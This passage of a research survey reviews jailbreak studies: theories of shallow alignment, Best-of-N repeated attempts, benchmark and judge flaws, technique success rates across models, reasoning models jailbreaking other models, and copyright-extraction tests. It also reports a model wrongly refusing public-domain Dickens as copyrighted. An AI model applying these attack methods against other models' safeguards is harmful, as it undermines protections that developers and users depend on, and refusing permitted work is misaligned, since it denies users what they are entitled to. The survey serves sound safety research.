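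Lyu and colleagues then found a gap in this remedy. They inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, again by editing the model's reply. After a 25-token insertion, a model with the deeper training continued harmfully 18% of the time, compared with 4% when a passage of the same length came at the start. A model trained on mid-reply insertions continued harmfully after only 3% of them. The underlying weakness may be the model's tendency to continue whatever text is already in its reply, wherever that text appears.

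Other recent work also suggests that shallowness results from particular training methods that developers could change. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply went on, even though the model kept writing. Still, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) treats shallow training as normal in current models.

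Most of these experiments used small open-weight models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end. It is less clear how well the theory fits models that write hidden reasoning before the first visible word, because they can work through a request before answering.

### Memorised text behind a refusal

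If safety training mainly changes which replies are likely, a model that refuses to recite a novel may still have most of it in its weights. Shida and colleagues say more generally that training suppresses harmful abilities without eliminating them.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which measured how much worse Anthropic's Claude models performed on standard tests when jailbroken. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Performance fell less on tasks that depended on recalling knowledge than on those that depended on reasoning. Recalling a fact is different from reciting a page, but this pattern is what one would expect if refusals hide stored material and leave it largely intact.

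Competing objectives could have an unusually strong effect for copyrighted text. Pretraining taught the model to predict the exact words of a famous book, perhaps many times over, so continuing a passage from it is very close to the task the model first learned. A request for dangerous advice has many possible answers, and the model was not trained as heavily on any one of them.

Mismatched generalisation implies that a model that has learned to refuse requests for a named book may not refuse the same task in an unfamiliar form. Shallow training would matter once the model has started reciting. In a well-memorised passage, each next word is almost certain, which is close to the idealised condition in the proof by Lyu and colleagues. These inferences are reasonable but still need to be tested on copyrighted text, because the experiments behind the theories used requests for harmful material.

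### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Safety training can make bad behaviour very rare, but Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still bring it out.

One theory describes the model's output as a mixture of two sources, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before the user enters a prompt. A prompt changes the shares. If its sentences are much more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the model's continuation will draw more heavily on P₋, just as a few lines of legal jargon make further legal jargon more likely.

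Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component always averages γ or lower, where γ is a negative number. Another number, β, is a minimum for how strongly each further sentence from P₋ tells the two components apart, on average. They prove that there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε above zero, however small α is.

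Because of the logarithm, training that makes the bad component much rarer adds little to the length of the prompt an attacker needs. With β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about nine sentences if the bad component's share is one in a million, and about sixteen if better training makes that share a million times smaller still. A protective system prompt also raises the required length, roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals work against the attacker, who must supply more text to outweigh them.

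The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The model must divide into two components that stay distinguishable however long the text grows, and the bad one must stay bad after any prompt. A model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so it can produce a bad sentence without having such a component. The prompt must fit within the amount of text the model can process. The proof builds this prompt by sampling from the bad component, which an outsider cannot normally isolate. It also covers only a model with fixed weights and no separate filter.

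Wolf and colleagues tried the construction on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the model's bad component, so they trained a copy of the model on disagreeable statements as a substitute and fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, as their estimates had suggested. This shows that the mechanism can operate in a real model, though the test relied on a substitute and disagreeableness is a mild fault.

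For copyright, the bad component would be something like a tendency to recite. The opening lines of a novel are much more typical of recitation than of chat, so including them in a prompt should shift the model toward reciting. However, the theorem requires this tendency to persist after any prompt, which is doubtful.

### What a filter can decide

Developers can also put a filter around the model. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined what such a filter could achieve in principle. They distinguish semantic filters, which check a text's meaning, from syntactic filters, which look for specified patterns in the text.

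Glukhov and colleagues base one of their arguments on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. No general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Models can write programs, so no filter can correctly judge everything they might write. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem describes idealised machines and does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Antivirus software is still useful despite having much the same problem.

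Another argument starts from a reversible code that the user and the model share but the filter's makers don't have. Any innocent-looking reply might then be the coded form of a forbidden one. If the filter checks only the reply, and must block everything that some user could decode into forbidden text, it has to block every reply or none. The proof assumes that the model can apply the code accurately, which was often untrue in 2023, though Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a model able to run programs could do so. It also assumes that the filter must never fail, and it doesn't cover filters that also check the user's instructions.

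Glukhov and colleagues add mosaic prompts, in which an attacker asks for harmless pieces in separate chats and assembles them afterwards. Their example is ransomware, a program that locks someone's files and demands payment. Each of its functions can have innocent uses, and a filter that checks one chat at a time has no information about the others. The attacker does need to know how the pieces fit together, and someone who knows that may not need the model much. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

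*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) extends this argument to prompts. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it constructs models for which no efficient filter can separate adversarial prompts from harmless ones. This rules out an efficient filter that works for every model, but it doesn't show that any commercial model has this property.

These results apply only partly to copyright filters, because comparing a reply with a stored book is a syntactic check that a computer can always complete. A coded copy could still get through. Mosaic prompts may be a greater problem for books than for ransomware, since the pieces only need to be put in page order. A filter that permits short quotations and checks each reply separately could pass every piece of a chapter. To detect this, it would have to track what a user had already received.

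### Repeated attempts

A safeguard that fails only occasionally can still be weak if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, that chance is about 23% for 258 attempts and about 99.4% for 5,179.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how often repeated attempts get a model to answer harmful requests. Their program makes random superficial changes to a request's text, sends each version to the model and stops when a reply appears harmful. They used 159 requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request succeeded for half of the requests and cost $9 in total.

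The simple formula fits these results badly. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, 41% after 100 attempts would imply a p of about 0.5%, and practically every request would have succeeded within 10,000 attempts, but more than a fifth never did. Requests differ in difficulty, so a run of failures suggests that the request is hard and that the next attempt will probably fail too. Hughes and colleagues found that largely the same requests were hard for most of the models. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found an even sharper split with a related attack, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100.

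Jailbreak attempts can depend on one another. A refusal stays in the conversation and makes another refusal more likely, unless the attacker starts a new chat. Attackers also learn from failures and change their approach. Developers may notice thousands of similar requests and block the account.

The random changes helped, as did the repetition. After 500 attempts, altered requests had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model. But when Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, they worked only 15% to 46% of the time on average, depending on the model. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that a high attack success rate can conceal this inconsistency.

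Hughes and colleagues also fitted a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. They used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. A power law can arise from averaging over requests with very different chances of success.

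Later work found exceptions to this power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B did not follow it, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates in its experiments did not follow a clean power law either. The power law is a convenient summary for some models, but extrapolating it far beyond the measured number of attempts is risky.

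Hughes and colleagues left copyright requests out of their test, though other researchers have since used Best-of-N on whole books. Repetition may suit copyright attacks well, because a program can recognise a success by matching words. Repetition cannot help if the model never memorised the passage, since the chance of success on each attempt is then practically zero. Failure is harder to interpret, because even if the attempts are independent, 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 3% per attempt.

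## Laboratory comparisons of jailbreak techniques on ethical limits

To compare jailbreak techniques, researchers apply each one to the same forbidden requests and count how often a model answers. Most of this work tests ethical limits, such as those on weapons, drugs, hacking and harassment. A technique's success rate can differ greatly between tests, and test design can account for most of the difference.

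### Families of technique

Sorting the techniques by the weakness they exploit gives roughly six families.

| Family | Weakness | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and invented authority | A model cannot check who is asking, and training has taught it to go along with a story | Assigns a character or claims a position that would make the forbidden answer seem appropriate |
| Disguised wording or encoding | Safety training covered fewer forms of text than pretraining did | Puts the request into a cipher, a rarely written language or computer code |
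| Gradual escalation | Safety training consists mostly of short exchanges | Starts with harmless questions and approaches the forbidden one over several turns |
| Long runs of examples | Models continue patterns that appear in the prompt | Fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions |
| Redefinition of the rules | Rules and requests both reach the model as text | Presents new rules under which the answer would be allowed |
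| Automated search | A safeguard that stops most wordings may miss a few | Uses a program or another model to write, test and revise prompts until one works |

The families overlap. An automated search may produce a role-play prompt, and some expert attacks combine a cipher with an assigned character. Xu and colleagues use seven classes instead, partly to separate attacks that need inside information, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. Most of the published techniques they list need only the model's replies, so an attacker with ordinary access could use them.

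### How a test is built

A laboratory test needs a set of forbidden requests, a technique for altering them, a target model and a judge that decides which replies count as successes. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests that produced at least one successful reply, not the share of all replies that were successful. A technique that gets 25 tries at each request therefore has an advantage over one that gets a single try.

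*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a technique that keeps rewording the request with DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of science fiction. On Vicuna, a small open-weight model, rewording succeeded for 64% of 50 requests and DeepInception for 32%. But rewording could use up to 25 replies per request, while DeepInception had one. When the researchers allowed each technique up to five replies, the ranking reversed, with rewording falling to 16% and DeepInception rising to 66%. They also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

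The requests can be faulty too. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular public set, are for bomb-making instructions. The set that Shen and colleagues used includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", without listing any. Another set includes a question about cannabis edibles that GPT-4 readily answers without a jailbreak prompt, so a technique can be scored as successful on it without overcoming a refusal.

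Souly and colleagues assembled a replacement, StrongREJECT, with 313 requests in six categories. They checked that leading models refused every request when asked directly, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The second check makes replies easier to judge and means that publishing them adds little danger, but it also excludes the rarer knowledge that developers most want to protect.

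### Empty answers counted as successes

Many early tests counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. One paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and gave the beginning of an answer about making a bomb as an example. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the full answers about the bomb contained nothing usable.

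The StrongREJECT judge is a language model with written scoring instructions. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1 gives

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that agrees enthusiastically and then offers nothing scores zero, the same as a refusal.

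To check StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and compared their median ratings with the scores from nine automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, checking for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's were 0.01 higher. The phrase check's ranking of jailbreak techniques had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse, so it tended to rank techniques higher when people found them less effective. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85.

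The researchers then used StrongREJECT to score 37 techniques. Only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, and both used another model to write the prompts. In PAIR, the attacking model repeatedly revises a request in response to the target's replies. In PAP, the attacking model rewrites the request using methods of persuasion. But an attacker who could try all 37 techniques and use the best one for each request would have averaged 0.95.

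Nguyen and colleagues later found an even larger effect from changing the judge. They tested translation into languages such as Zulu and Hmong on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each. By the refusal-phrase check, translation succeeded in 144 of 150 cases and was the best of eight techniques. When a model judged the replies using the StrongREJECT instructions, translation succeeded in only four cases and was the worst. The researchers examined 50 replies from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

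No judge in that study was consistently the strictest. A classifier trained on human preferences counted 94 successes for translation but none for DeepInception, which had 56 under the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers had no independent labels for the individual replies, so they could not determine how often each judge was wrong. They also used Qwen3-30B both to write the PAP prompts and to apply the StrongREJECT instructions. PAP came first under those instructions, but the result would be more persuasive with a separate judge.

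Xu and colleagues had labels from three human experts for 300 test items. A group of model judges that voted on each reply gave an overall success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the experts' rate. LlamaGuard, a single model trained to detect unsafe text, was 8.33 points off but used about one-eighteenth as many tokens. Model judges often misjudged replies that opened agreeably or put harmful material inside a story. Some features that help a prompt get past the target model can therefore also mislead the judge.

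Llama 2 answered none of Nguyen and colleagues' 50 requests when asked once without a jailbreak. When they asked each plain request 100 times, grading with the StrongREJECT instructions found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. A technique that makes 100 attempts therefore has to outperform 100 plain attempts, not one, to show that its wording makes a difference.

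### Thirteen techniques on ten models

Xu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and tried 13 techniques on ten models, with multi-turn attacks limited to 20 turns. GPT-4o classified the replies, LlamaGuard classified them again as a check, and human reviewers settled disagreements. Including trials of defences, the researchers made more than 48,000 attempts.

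| Target model | Average success rate | Most successful technique | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% | ReNeLLM | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | ReNeLLM | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | GPTFuzzer | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | ActorBreaker | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | LLM-Adaptive | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | LLM-Adaptive | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | LLM-Adaptive | 95.0% |
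| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | LLM-Adaptive | 99.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.8% | LLM-Adaptive | 95.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9% | LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM | 91.0% |

ReNeLLM hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, such as completing a piece of code. ActorBreaker escalates its requests over a conversation, and GPTFuzzer generates variations of existing jailbreak prompts. LLM-Adaptive searches for text that makes the target model likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement, which exploits a weakness that Qi and colleagues had described.

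The averages make the most resistant models look safer than they are, because a real attacker would not choose techniques at random. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 23.2% of the time on average, but ReNeLLM succeeded for nearly four requests in five. Newer models were not always more resistant. Qwen3 235B, released in 2025, did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023. Xu and colleagues suggest that o1-mini and Claude did well because of training in reasoning about safety, extensive red teaming and several layers of safeguards. This is plausible, but they could not test it because the developers disclose only part of what they did.

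Newer models might also do well because their training included HarmBench, which appeared in early 2024. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained two older models on its requests. The average jailbreak success rate against these models fell by about 28 percentage points to 32.1%, but stayed above the 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude. The researchers also wrote new requests that overlapped little with HarmBench. With these, the average success rate against Claude hardly changed, while the rate against o1-mini rose to roughly a quarter. They conclude that exposure to HarmBench explains only part of the improvement.

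That conclusion seems right for Claude, but it fits Qwen2.5-Max less well. LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on HarmBench, but they succeeded 74% and 66% of the time on the new requests. ReNeLLM's success rate against Claude, however, fell from 79.5% to 36%. A ranking based on one set of requests may therefore not hold for another.

ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate of the 13 techniques, at 66.6%, but was also the least consistent. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions and measured the standard deviation of the results, which averaged 0.44 for ReNeLLM and 0.03 for LLM-Adaptive. A technique that works three times in four, or only once in four, would have a standard deviation close to 0.44. A low standard deviation doesn't imply success, because a technique that always fails has a standard deviation of zero. LLM-Adaptive also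 used by far the most tokens, about 444,000 per request on Llama 3 8B, compared with under 900 for a simple technique that puts the request into code.

The researchers also added five defences, one at a time, to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The best defence, a filter that examines the model's internal state as it processes the prompt, blocked nearly all successful attacks for most techniques, but cut ActorBreaker's success rate by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. The filter caused little or no loss of accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic, logic and trivia. However, those tasks are a poor test for over-refusal, because a filter that wrongly blocks questions about household chemicals could still allow every arithmetic problem.

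Results like these become outdated quickly. LLM-Adaptive appeared in 2024 and failed completely against o1-mini. Souly and colleagues found that strings from an automated search worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o, and suspected that newer models had been trained against them. Laboratory researchers also often test a model without the finished product's separate filters. Most of the 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* no longer get past Anthropic's current filters, even though experienced red-teamers wrote many of them. High success rates on old, unfiltered models can therefore overstate the danger of a current product, but low rates can understate it because most laboratory tests use published techniques unchanged, while an attacker who meets a new safeguard may adapt.

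### Models that attack other models

Automated jailbreak attacks used to need a fairly elaborate set-up. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before replying, could jailbreak other models with little more than an instruction. They gave four reasoning models a system prompt containing a harmful request and general advice on persuasion. Each then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, starting with a greeting and receiving no further help.

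The 70 requests covered seven topics, including cybercrime, poison, weapons and self-harm. Three models judged every reply on a scale from 0 to 5. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only a 5 as a success, a score they meant for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. The judges agreed only moderately on exact scores. They were not fully independent, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target.

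The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not that 97% of conversations succeeded. Only between 2.3% and 7.9% of the targets' individual replies reached the top score, depending on the topic. Quoted alone, that range would understate the risk, because many replies came early in a conversation, before the attacker had asked for anything harmful.

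Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to at least one attacker for 90% of the requests. The figure was 71% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, 61% for GPT-4o, 34% for o4-mini, 33% for Llama 3.1 70B and 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

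When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3 reached the top score only about 4% of the time, so the conversations made a difference. The attackers' messages contained flattery or attempts to build rapport in 85% of cases and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. The attackers' instructions already included most of these methods, and the models added little of their own.

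Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential for an attacking model. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a random sample of the requests, only four of 900 replies reached the top score. One model is weak evidence for such a general claim. Reasoning ability was not sufficient either, since Qwen3 235B often told the target its strategy or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues describe attacking models with only about a billion weights that got past much larger models after being trained for the task with reinforcement learning. Such training may be able to replace general reasoning ability.

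The paper also warns of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models undermines the safeguards of earlier ones. The experiment shows that some models could undermine other models' safeguards in 2025, but it did not follow successive generations of attackers and targets. Claude 4 Sonnet's 3% suggests that developers can also make targets much harder to attack.

A simple countermeasure worked well in a small trial of ten requests. The researchers attached a fixed reminder to every message from DeepSeek-R1, telling the target model to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards something harmful. Only five of 900 messages then led to a top-scoring reply. The trial did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse innocent users.

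### The jailbreak tax

A judge can more easily tell whether an answer is specific and convincing than whether it is correct, so a confidently worded recipe with a fatal mistake might get the top score from StrongREJECT. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how much a jailbreak prompt worsens the answer, an effect called the jailbreak tax.

In an early study, Souly and colleagues tested how 37 jailbreak techniques affect the quality of a model's answers when refusals are not a factor. They applied the techniques to Dolphin, an open-weight model that already answers harmful requests, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the techniques that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers.

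Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made the effect easier to measure by turning harmless questions into forbidden ones. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then used jailbreak prompts to get answers they could mark. If B is the original model's accuracy and J is its accuracy in the replies that got past the refusal, the tax is

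(B − J) / B.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreak techniques. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, which would leave the model solving about 8%. Prompts with long runs of examples reduced accuracy only slightly, but on the biology questions they got past the refusal less than 20% of the time. Countermanding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the refusal itself had not damaged the model's ability.

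The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards by rewording mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking. Because strange wording might cause mistakes even when nothing is forbidden, they compared accuracy on these problems with accuracy on problems reworded to involve unicorns and magic potions. PAIR got an answer more than 99% of the time, but across the techniques accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

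PAIR's poor result seems to conflict with its high StrongREJECT score. The two probably differ because PAIR rewrites the request. Changing one number in a mathematics problem changes the answer, but a somewhat altered question about fraud may still produce useful advice. Nikolić and colleagues tried to keep the question intact by telling the attacking model to change only the context around it, but the model may not always have done so.

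They also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and found that jailbreaks did not reduce the larger models' performance any less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by researchers at Anthropic, reached the opposite conclusion a year later. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost less than a quarter as much of its normal performance as Haiku 4.5. Averaged over five sets of biology questions, accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus.

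The two studies may be measuring different kinds of damage. Most of the Anthropic attacks were ciphers, and the weaker models often failed because they could not decode the question. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. PAIR uses another model to rewrite the question, which none of the Anthropic attacks did. If the rewrite removes a detail, a more capable model cannot recover it, even if it is better at decoding ciphers.

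The average performance loss across models was also larger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that needed the least (12.0%). Longer jailbreak prompts tended to reduce performance more. However, a strong attack does not always reduce performance much. One that places automatically discovered text before the request got past Anthropic's filters at least 92% of the time on each of three models, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its performance at the highest reasoning setting.

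The Anthropic researchers therefore advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. They tested only Claude models and used harmless multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous requests, but the advice is sensible because a strong attack can reduce performance by so little. The tax may still be substantial on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a multi-step biology task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average.

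## Experiments with jailbreak prompts on copyright limits

Jailbreak prompts that work on ethical limits may not work on copyright limits, because a model can only copy a text that it has memorised. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested copyright limits with 76 jailbreak prompts originally written for ChatGPT, and describes this as the first systematic evaluation of jailbreak attacks on copyright limits. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) had included copyright requests a few months earlier, but only as one category in a much broader comparison.

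### How SHIELD measured copying

Liu and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they chose works famous enough that the models had probably encountered them.

| Collection | Number of works | Copyright status |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling books | 50 | Protected in most countries |
| Best-selling books | 100 | Public domain in most countries |
| Best-selling books | 20 | Protected in some countries and free to copy in others |
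| Most-streamed songs on Spotify | 100 | Protected |
| Well-known English poems | 100 | Public domain |

The books with mixed status include *Gone with the Wind* and *The Old Man and the Sea*. The researchers kept only the first 1,000 words of each text.

The experiments covered eight models, all since replaced by newer ones. Five were commercial: Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other three were small open-weight models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

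In the direct test, the researchers asked for a song or poem by its title, or for the first 100 words of a book. In the jailbreak test, they inserted the same request into each of the 76 jailbreak prompts and replaced the names ChatGPT and OpenAI with those of the target model and its maker. The prompts used familiar methods such as role-play, claims of special authority, and disguising the request as a different task.

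To measure copying, Liu and colleagues used the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both the original and the reply. If a book contains the sentence "The grey cat slept on the warm stone wall until noon" and a model writes "The grey cat sat on the warm stone step until noon", the longest shared run is "on the warm stone", which gives a score of four words. The measure is easy to interpret, but a single changed word ends the run.

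ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. The two sentences about the cat share nine of their 11 words in this way, so they score 9/11, or 0.82. The researchers included ROUGE-L mainly for short works, because a 40-word match is a tiny part of a novel but may be a large part of a song. Low scores are hard to interpret, since unrelated English texts also share words such as "the" and "of". Claude refused every direct request for a protected book, yet its replies still averaged 0.079.

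The refusal rate is the share of replies that match a list of stock phrases, including apologies and offers of a summary. A reply that apologizes for something unrelated and then gives the requested text could count as a refusal, while a refusal without a stock phrase, such as "That one belongs to its publisher", might not. Some of the jailbreak prompts ask for a moral disclaimer before the answer, so a reply could count as a refusal and still contain the forbidden text. Liu and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal when a commercial service blocked it.

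### Jailbreak prompts and protected books

The table gives the results for the 50 protected books. A "run" is the longest common substring in one reply, in words.

| Model | Refusals, direct | Refusals, jailbreak | Average run, direct | Average run, jailbreak | Longest run, direct | Longest run, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 97.4% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 8 | 128 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 91.2% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 17 | 169 |
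| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18% | 81.4% | 17.8 | 4.9 | 114 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 22.0% | 10.4 | 5.5 | 65 | 86 |
| Gemini Pro | 2% | 20.8% | 5.6 | 4.0 | 83 | 130 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 13.9% | 9.6 | 6.5 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 17.4% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 22 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 3.2% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5 | 19 |

Six of the eight models refused more often with a jailbreak prompt than without one, and copied less on average. The exceptions were Claude and GPT-4o, whose average run of copied text grew by less than a word. The abstract's statement that jailbreaks "can significantly increase the volume of copyrighted output" is therefore true of some replies but not of the typical one.

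The longest runs look much more worrying. Claude's rose from 8 words to 128, about half a printed page, and GPT-4o's from 17 to 169, although the request was for only 100 words. The averages barely moved because each covers 3,800 replies (76 prompts on 50 books), so a single 128-word run adds only about 0.03 words. The average shows what an attacker could expect from picking one of these prompts at random, while the maximum shows the best result from trying every prompt on every book.

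Comparing the maxima is also slightly unfair, because the direct test produced only 50 replies per model. The small drop in Claude's refusals could be due to chance. If Claude's true refusal rate for direct requests were 97.4%, and refusals were independent, it would still refuse all 50 about 27% of the time. A fairer test would have included 76 ordinary rewordings of each direct request.

Jailbreak prompts achieved little on some models that already rarely refused. Llama 3's longest run was 98 words in both tests, and GPT-3.5's became shorter despite 76 times as many replies. These models were probably limited by how much of the books they had memorised.

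GPT-3.5 behaved differently with songs. It refused 95% of direct requests for lyrics and reproduced at most five words in a row. With jailbreak prompts, it refused 76.8% and once reproduced 314 words in a row. Its highest ROUGE-L score was 0.997, so it must have reproduced at least one song almost completely.

GPT-3.5 refused 18% of direct requests for protected books, 5% for books with mixed status and 95% for songs. With jailbreak prompts, its refusal rates for all three were between 77% and 81%. The model seems to have responded mostly to the jailbreak wording and much less to the work requested. This fits Shen and colleagues' suspicion that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, or a filter around it, to recognise well-known jailbreak prompts.

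Liu and colleagues suggest three reasons why most of the prompts failed. Their writers had not designed them for copyright limits, developers had probably trained newer models to resist them, and a long, complicated prompt may confuse a model. Such confusion could explain why Mistral, which hardly ever refused, copied even less with jailbreak prompts than without them. The prompts that worked differed considerably from model to model, so none was a universal jailbreak for copyrighted text.

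### Opening passages and automated rewriting

The researchers also gave the models the first 50 words of each work with no instruction, and measured how much of the following text they reproduced. GPT-4o had refused 98% of direct requests for protected books, but it refused none of these prompts. The runs of text it reproduced averaged 8.7 words, three times the average with jailbreak prompts, and the longest was 119 words. Claude still refused half of the prompts.

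This prompt contains no argument, disguise or character, so it is not a jailbreak prompt in the usual sense. The result supports the idea that a model trained to refuse explicit requests may not refuse when given only a passage. It also suggests that the 76 jailbreak prompts were a fairly weak test of GPT-4o's safeguards.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues used PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising a request, on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Claude declined to help write the attacks, so GPT-3.5 wrote them for both models. Claude's refusals for protected books fell from 100% to 22%, and its average run rose from 2.3 words to 25. Its longest run was 83 words, shorter than the longest from the 76 prompts, but PAIR worked far more consistently. PAIR made almost no difference to GPT-3.5, which had refused only 18% of the direct requests.

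After each attempt, the researchers scored the reply by its longest common substring with the book and used that score to guide the next revision. Because this requires a copy of the book, it doesn't help someone who is trying to obtain the text. A publisher could realistically use it to look for evidence of memorisation, as could a developer testing its own safeguards.

### Refusing to recite Dickens

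A model that refused every request for a book would score perfectly on the protected collection, so Liu and colleagues ran the same tests on public-domain works. Across direct requests and opening passages combined, Claude refused 75% of the time for public-domain books and 81% for poems. In one example, it declined to give the first 1,000 words of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* (1859) and said that this would be copying "copyrighted material".

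Claude's combined refusal rate for protected books was also 75%, so it showed no sign of distinguishing them from public-domain books. GPT-4o did much better, refusing 49% of the time for protected books, 2% for public-domain books and 1.5% for poems. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the distinction backwards, with no refusals for protected books and 17% for public-domain ones. The other five models rarely refused public-domain works, but most rarely refused protected books either.

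PAIR also worked on the public-domain books, where it cut Claude's refusals from 100% of direct requests to 15% and raised the average run from 2.7 words to 39. These results show that Claude had memorised at least parts of these books and was withholding text it had no legal reason to withhold. Liu and colleagues suggest that a service could jailbreak its own model whenever it has confirmed that a work is free to copy.

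### Copyright as one category among many

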